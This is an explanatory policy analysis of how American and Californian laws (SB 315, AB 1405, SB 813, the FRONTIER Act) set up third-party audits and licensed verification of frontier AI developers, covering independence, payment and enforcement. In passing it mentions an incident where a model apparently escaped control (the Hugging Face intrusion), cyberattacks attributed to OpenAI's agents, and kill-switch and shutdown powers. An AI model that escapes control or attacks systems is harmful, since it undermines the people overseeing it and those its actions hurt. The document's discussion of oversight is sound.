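A law that protects engineers who talk to assessors, or that makes audits compulsory, has to define who counts as an assessor. It also has to settle who picks the assessor and who pays, because an assessor that needs a company's next contract may hesitate to criticise it.

Lawmakers have four main options. They can leave audits voluntary and let each company choose its assessor, require yearly audits by registered firms, license a few specialised assessors (independent verification organisations, or IVOs), or have a government agency review the models. By the end of 2026, American politicians had proposed or enacted some version of each.

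### Audits that companies choose

The Trump administration prefers voluntary audits. CNBC reports that the president praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and does not want to slow an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. According to the opinion newsletter amuse on X, Vice President Vance acknowledged in September that AI carries real risks but was uneasy that the leading companies were the ones asking for rules. An established company can afford a compliance department that a new competitor can't, so it may gain from rules that seem to burden everyone.

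METR's voluntary audits of Anthropic also involve deeper access than any American law in force requires. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment only satisfies a legal requirement. Assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes.

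The main weakness is that a company can end the arrangement, pick a friendlier assessor or never invite one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, says evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR described "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters.

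### Mandatory audits by registered firms

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires these developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

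The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general can also request the report, but the developer may redact their copy, so state officials could see less than the private auditor did.

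The audit checks whether the developer meets the Act's requirements, above all whether it follows its safety framework. The audit shares a weakness with SB 53, because a developer can easily comply with a lax framework.

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but does not register or license them. California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires auditors to register but doesn't make anyone hire a registered one. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). According to Mondaq, this is an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so METR's search for misbehaving models at OpenAI would probably not count.

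A registered auditor may not review its own earlier work or use anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. Auditors also can't seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that rule, so an auditor could in principle start talks the day after finishing. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years.

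A system that combined the two states' laws would have the advantages of checking every large developer every year and letting many firms compete for the work. But registration is weak evidence of a firm's skill. A firm registers by submitting its contact details, certifications, services and written procedures, and licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the rules. An accounting firm may be very good at checking whether a company followed its escalation procedure but not know how to bring out a model's hacking ability.

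### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private assessors owes much to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar. They argued that governments lack the speed and expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. Their alternative works roughly like this:

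1. The government sets an outcome that companies must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve that outcome.
3. Every company must buy regulation from one of them, but can choose which.
4. The private regulators compete on price and try to invent better methods.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any private regulator whose clients miss the target.

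The last step is supposed to stop competition from producing lax regulators, but it works only if the government can measure the outcome. For self-driving cars, the government could count crashes. But catastrophes are so rare that a careless private regulator might keep its licence for decades.

Fathom, a policy non-profit, turned the idea into a proposal for IVOs in June 2025. California's SB 813, which Newsom signed together with AB 1405, adopts only part of it. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency designates IVOs that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. IVOs may charge the companies they assess market rates, but their fees can't depend on the result. The state sets no required outcomes, and the law expressly doesn't require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. An earlier version, described in the California Assembly Privacy and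 Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, would have required a state commission to write a minimum standard and an advanced one.

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027 and the deadline for the auditor registry from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. In it, he also asked for expert advice on whether to place IVOs inside the laboratories, have them verify developers' safety reports, require a "kill switch" and widen the definition of a reportable incident.

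Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the resulting report, which Newsom released on 18 November, according to Random Lengths News. Its proposals would add most of what SB 813 lacks. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It would also license auditors, and could revoke the licences of those that lost their independence or lacked technical skill.

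Four legislators drafted bills based on the report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would set safety standards and require evaluations. In early December, Newsom said he planned to issue another executive order the following week so that state agencies could prepare for these laws before the legislature passed them. His successor, Xavier Becerra, called the report a starting point and promised to move quickly on standards and independent verification.

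### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. The table compares the sponsors' text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with the state laws. Except for California's rules for auditors, every provision in the table applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

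| | California (AB 1405 and SB 813) | Illinois (SB 315) | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size test** | None; the laws regulate auditors | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
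| **Duty to undergo checks** | None | Yearly audit | Yearly audit | Yearly audit, plus ongoing assessment with a report at least every six months |
| **Who may check** | Registered auditors; IVO status is optional | Any competent third party | Any competent third party | For the ongoing assessment, an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
| **Standard** | Relevant state law | The Act, including the developer's own framework | The developer's own framework, which must meet federal minimum requirements | For the ongoing assessment, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" |
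| **Start** | 2029 for the ban on unregistered auditors | 1 January 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the first licensed IVO has room for a client |

The sponsors say they want to regulate only the most powerful developers. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin describes the targets as a "handful of companies". Counting AI spending improves on a test based only on revenue, but a developer must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to qualify as large, so a well-funded start-up with no sales would still avoid the audits. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it couldn't respond if more efficient training made smaller models dangerous.

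The definition of acceptable mitigation is also odd, because a developer meets the standard if its model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. A model with large enough benefits could therefore pass with poor safeguards. An IVO would have to weigh new medicines, for example, against a small chance of mass deaths, which is a political choice more than a technical one.

Each licence applicant would propose its own tests and methods, and Commerce would decide whether they were adequate. Two IVOs could therefore measure the same model differently, and a developer could hire the one whose tests suited it. To discourage lax checks, Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

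The bill would also stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples. If the bill had become law on December 31, 2026, large developers would have had to hire their first federal auditors by December 31, 2027, one day before the Illinois audit duty starts. The Illinois audits would then probably never happen. California's auditor registry might survive, because it imposes duties on auditors rather than developers.

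Licensing lets a government use specialists it could not recruit, under rules it controls. The main risk is that few organisations will qualify. *amuse on X* compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage works like a ban. The newsletter recommends that Commerce publish waiting times and that developers be allowed to take valid test results from one assessor to another. The bill orders a yearly study of the assessor market, but this would not by itself increase the number of assessors.

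### Review by a government agency

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to *amuse on X*. A public agency doesn't depend on developers for goodwill or future contracts. It can use classified questions to test for nuclear weapons knowledge and apply the same tests to every company more easily than competing IVOs can.

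But the agency would have to recruit scarce specialists on government salaries, and its mistakes would affect the whole industry at once. It would also answer to politicians, who may want to favour one company or punish another. Publicly run review can also be secretive, as with the unpublished rulebook for the administration's voluntary scheme.

The closest existing model is bank supervision, which Anthropic compares to its arrangement with METR. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps its examiners inside the largest American national banks all year, so a bank can't simply clean up its records before an annual visit. The examiners' findings stay confidential, which lets a bank fix a weakness without frightening its depositors. Banks pay for supervision through fees based mainly on their size. Senior examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they supervised.

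A public supervisor can also become dependent on the companies that pay it if they are free to leave. Before 2008, an American lender could change its supervisor by changing its legal form. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. The agency relied on fees from the firms it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied between 12% and 15% of its revenue. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the agency.

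Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with 31 supervisory findings open, about three times as many as similar banks had. Its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had seen many of the problems but not made the bank fix them. An assessor embedded at an AI company could also have excellent access and fail to get problems fixed.

### What auditors learned about payment

In 1933, when Congress was preparing to require audits of companies that sell shares to the public, a senator asked the accountants' representative who audited the auditors. "Our conscience," he replied. Congress left the audits to private accountants, whom the companies chose and paid. Thousands of shareholders could then rely on a single audit.

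The energy company Enron made the weakness of this arrangement notorious. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed in 2001. The $52 million was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners in its Houston office needed Enron's business. Hiring a giant accounting firm to assess an AI company would therefore not guarantee independence.

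Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audited company still pays its auditor, but independent directors hire the auditor, the lead partner has to rotate after five years, and the auditor can't sell the client many kinds of consulting. The act also created a board to inspect auditors, funded by a levy on listed companies. SB 315 doesn't require rotation or selection by independent directors, and it doesn't expressly forbid an auditor from selling the developer other services. The FRONTIER Act would leave most conflict-of-interest rules for its IVOs to the Commerce Department.

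Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond ratings. Before the 2008 crisis, sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain bonds. The final law only ordered a study, and regulators never adopted the system.

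*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence that assigning auditors can work. It reports an experiment on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had other people repeat some of the measurements, and later added bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories polluted less.

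The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to the assignment alone. Repeating a pollution reading is also much easier than repeating an investigation of an AI company. The FRONTIER Act does provide for something similar, since Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings.

### Who can pay, and who can do the work?

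The November report suggests that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting companies hire their own. Even with only three qualified assessors, one of which had just worked for the company, the state could choose between the other two, and this would prevent the company from shopping around. An assessor without specialist expertise in a field such as biology could subcontract that part of the evaluation, as the FRONTIER Act allows.

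For now, assessors get their money from very different sources. CNBC reports that METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, although the committed money may take years to arrive. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face intrusion. Donations keep assessors from depending on the company under review, but donors have their own opinions and can stop giving.

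Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million from investors. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its evaluation work, citing the urgency, although the two companies also have a large commercial partnership, announced in December 2025. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

A pool would not have to be expensive. If a thorough assessment cost $5 million a year, ten developers would need $50 million. A developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's revenue test for very large developers would earn about $1.7 billion a year, and its $5 million share would be 0.3% of that. The pool could charge each developer according to its size, so that a developer would save nothing by dismissing an assessor or receiving a bad report. The surcharge in California's November report would instead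 raise money for the planned CalCompute cluster by adding to the fees that companies pay auditors.

Qualified assessors are harder to find than the money to pay them. If ten developers each needed a resident team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, they would need 60 assessors, more than METR's entire full-time staff. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff and with full editorial control. Two teams at each developer would make it harder for one timid assessor to decide the outcome, but would require twice as many people. Registering more firms would not be enough, because people must also be trained to do the work. Training will take longer than registration, which is a good reason to phase in the most demanding assessments, starting with the developers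 whose models are most capable.

### When a check fails

Illinois requires the auditor to describe any material departures from the law and recommend improvements. The FRONTIER Act sets out a fuller procedure for very large developers:

1. The IVO sends its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
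3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends Commerce that opinion and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk at any point, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

A developer that refuses access or doesn't hire an IVO could be fined up to $1 million a day. But the bill itself sets no fine for ignoring an IVO's recommendations. Commerce could make some corrections mandatory through its own rules. If it didn't, a developer could receive a damning opinion, send it to Commerce as required and carry on, even if the danger was serious, as long as it wasn't imminent.

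If a model posed an imminent danger, the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The order would normally also cover later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs, so developers couldn't use distillation to get around it. Fines could reach $10 million a day per violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might prefer to pay the fines. The threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably deter its executives more.

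*amuse on X* objects that a small developer may not survive such an order, because investors and engineers leave long before the case ends. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. But the developer could get a Commerce Department hearing within weeks, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

California's November report would give the state a similar power to shut down models when a company refuses to contain them. It would also make developers of large AI systems show in advance that they can switch their models off. Developers could switch off only the copies they control, not copies made from published or stolen weights.

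Officials can only act on incidents they hear about. In Illinois, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face intrusion might not have qualified. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both require a report within 72 hours. California currently allows 15 days, but its experts recommend 48 hours.

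If all these checks fail, the remaining remedy is a lawsuit. In the week of the November report, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit doesn't require anyone to have predicted the harm or written a rule against it, and it can make a company pay for damage to others. But the state could sue only after the attacks, and a court may take years to decide who was at fault. No payment would be adequate for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people, and the company might not have the money.

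The risk of lawsuits also affects whether companies want audits. Under SB 813, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI but doesn't decide the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may count it in the company's favour. It could also count against the company if it found a fault that the company then ignored. Where audits are voluntary, a company that suspects a fault therefore has a reason not to commission an audit.

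Assessors worry about lawsuits too. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from nearly all claims arising from a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, small non-profits might refuse the work, since $1 billion in damage would be 14 times METR's recent commitments. But fear of being sued helps keep financial auditors careful. An IVO with this immunity would mainly risk losing its licence and reputation, so Commerce would have to be willing to revoke licences even when few replacement assessors were available.
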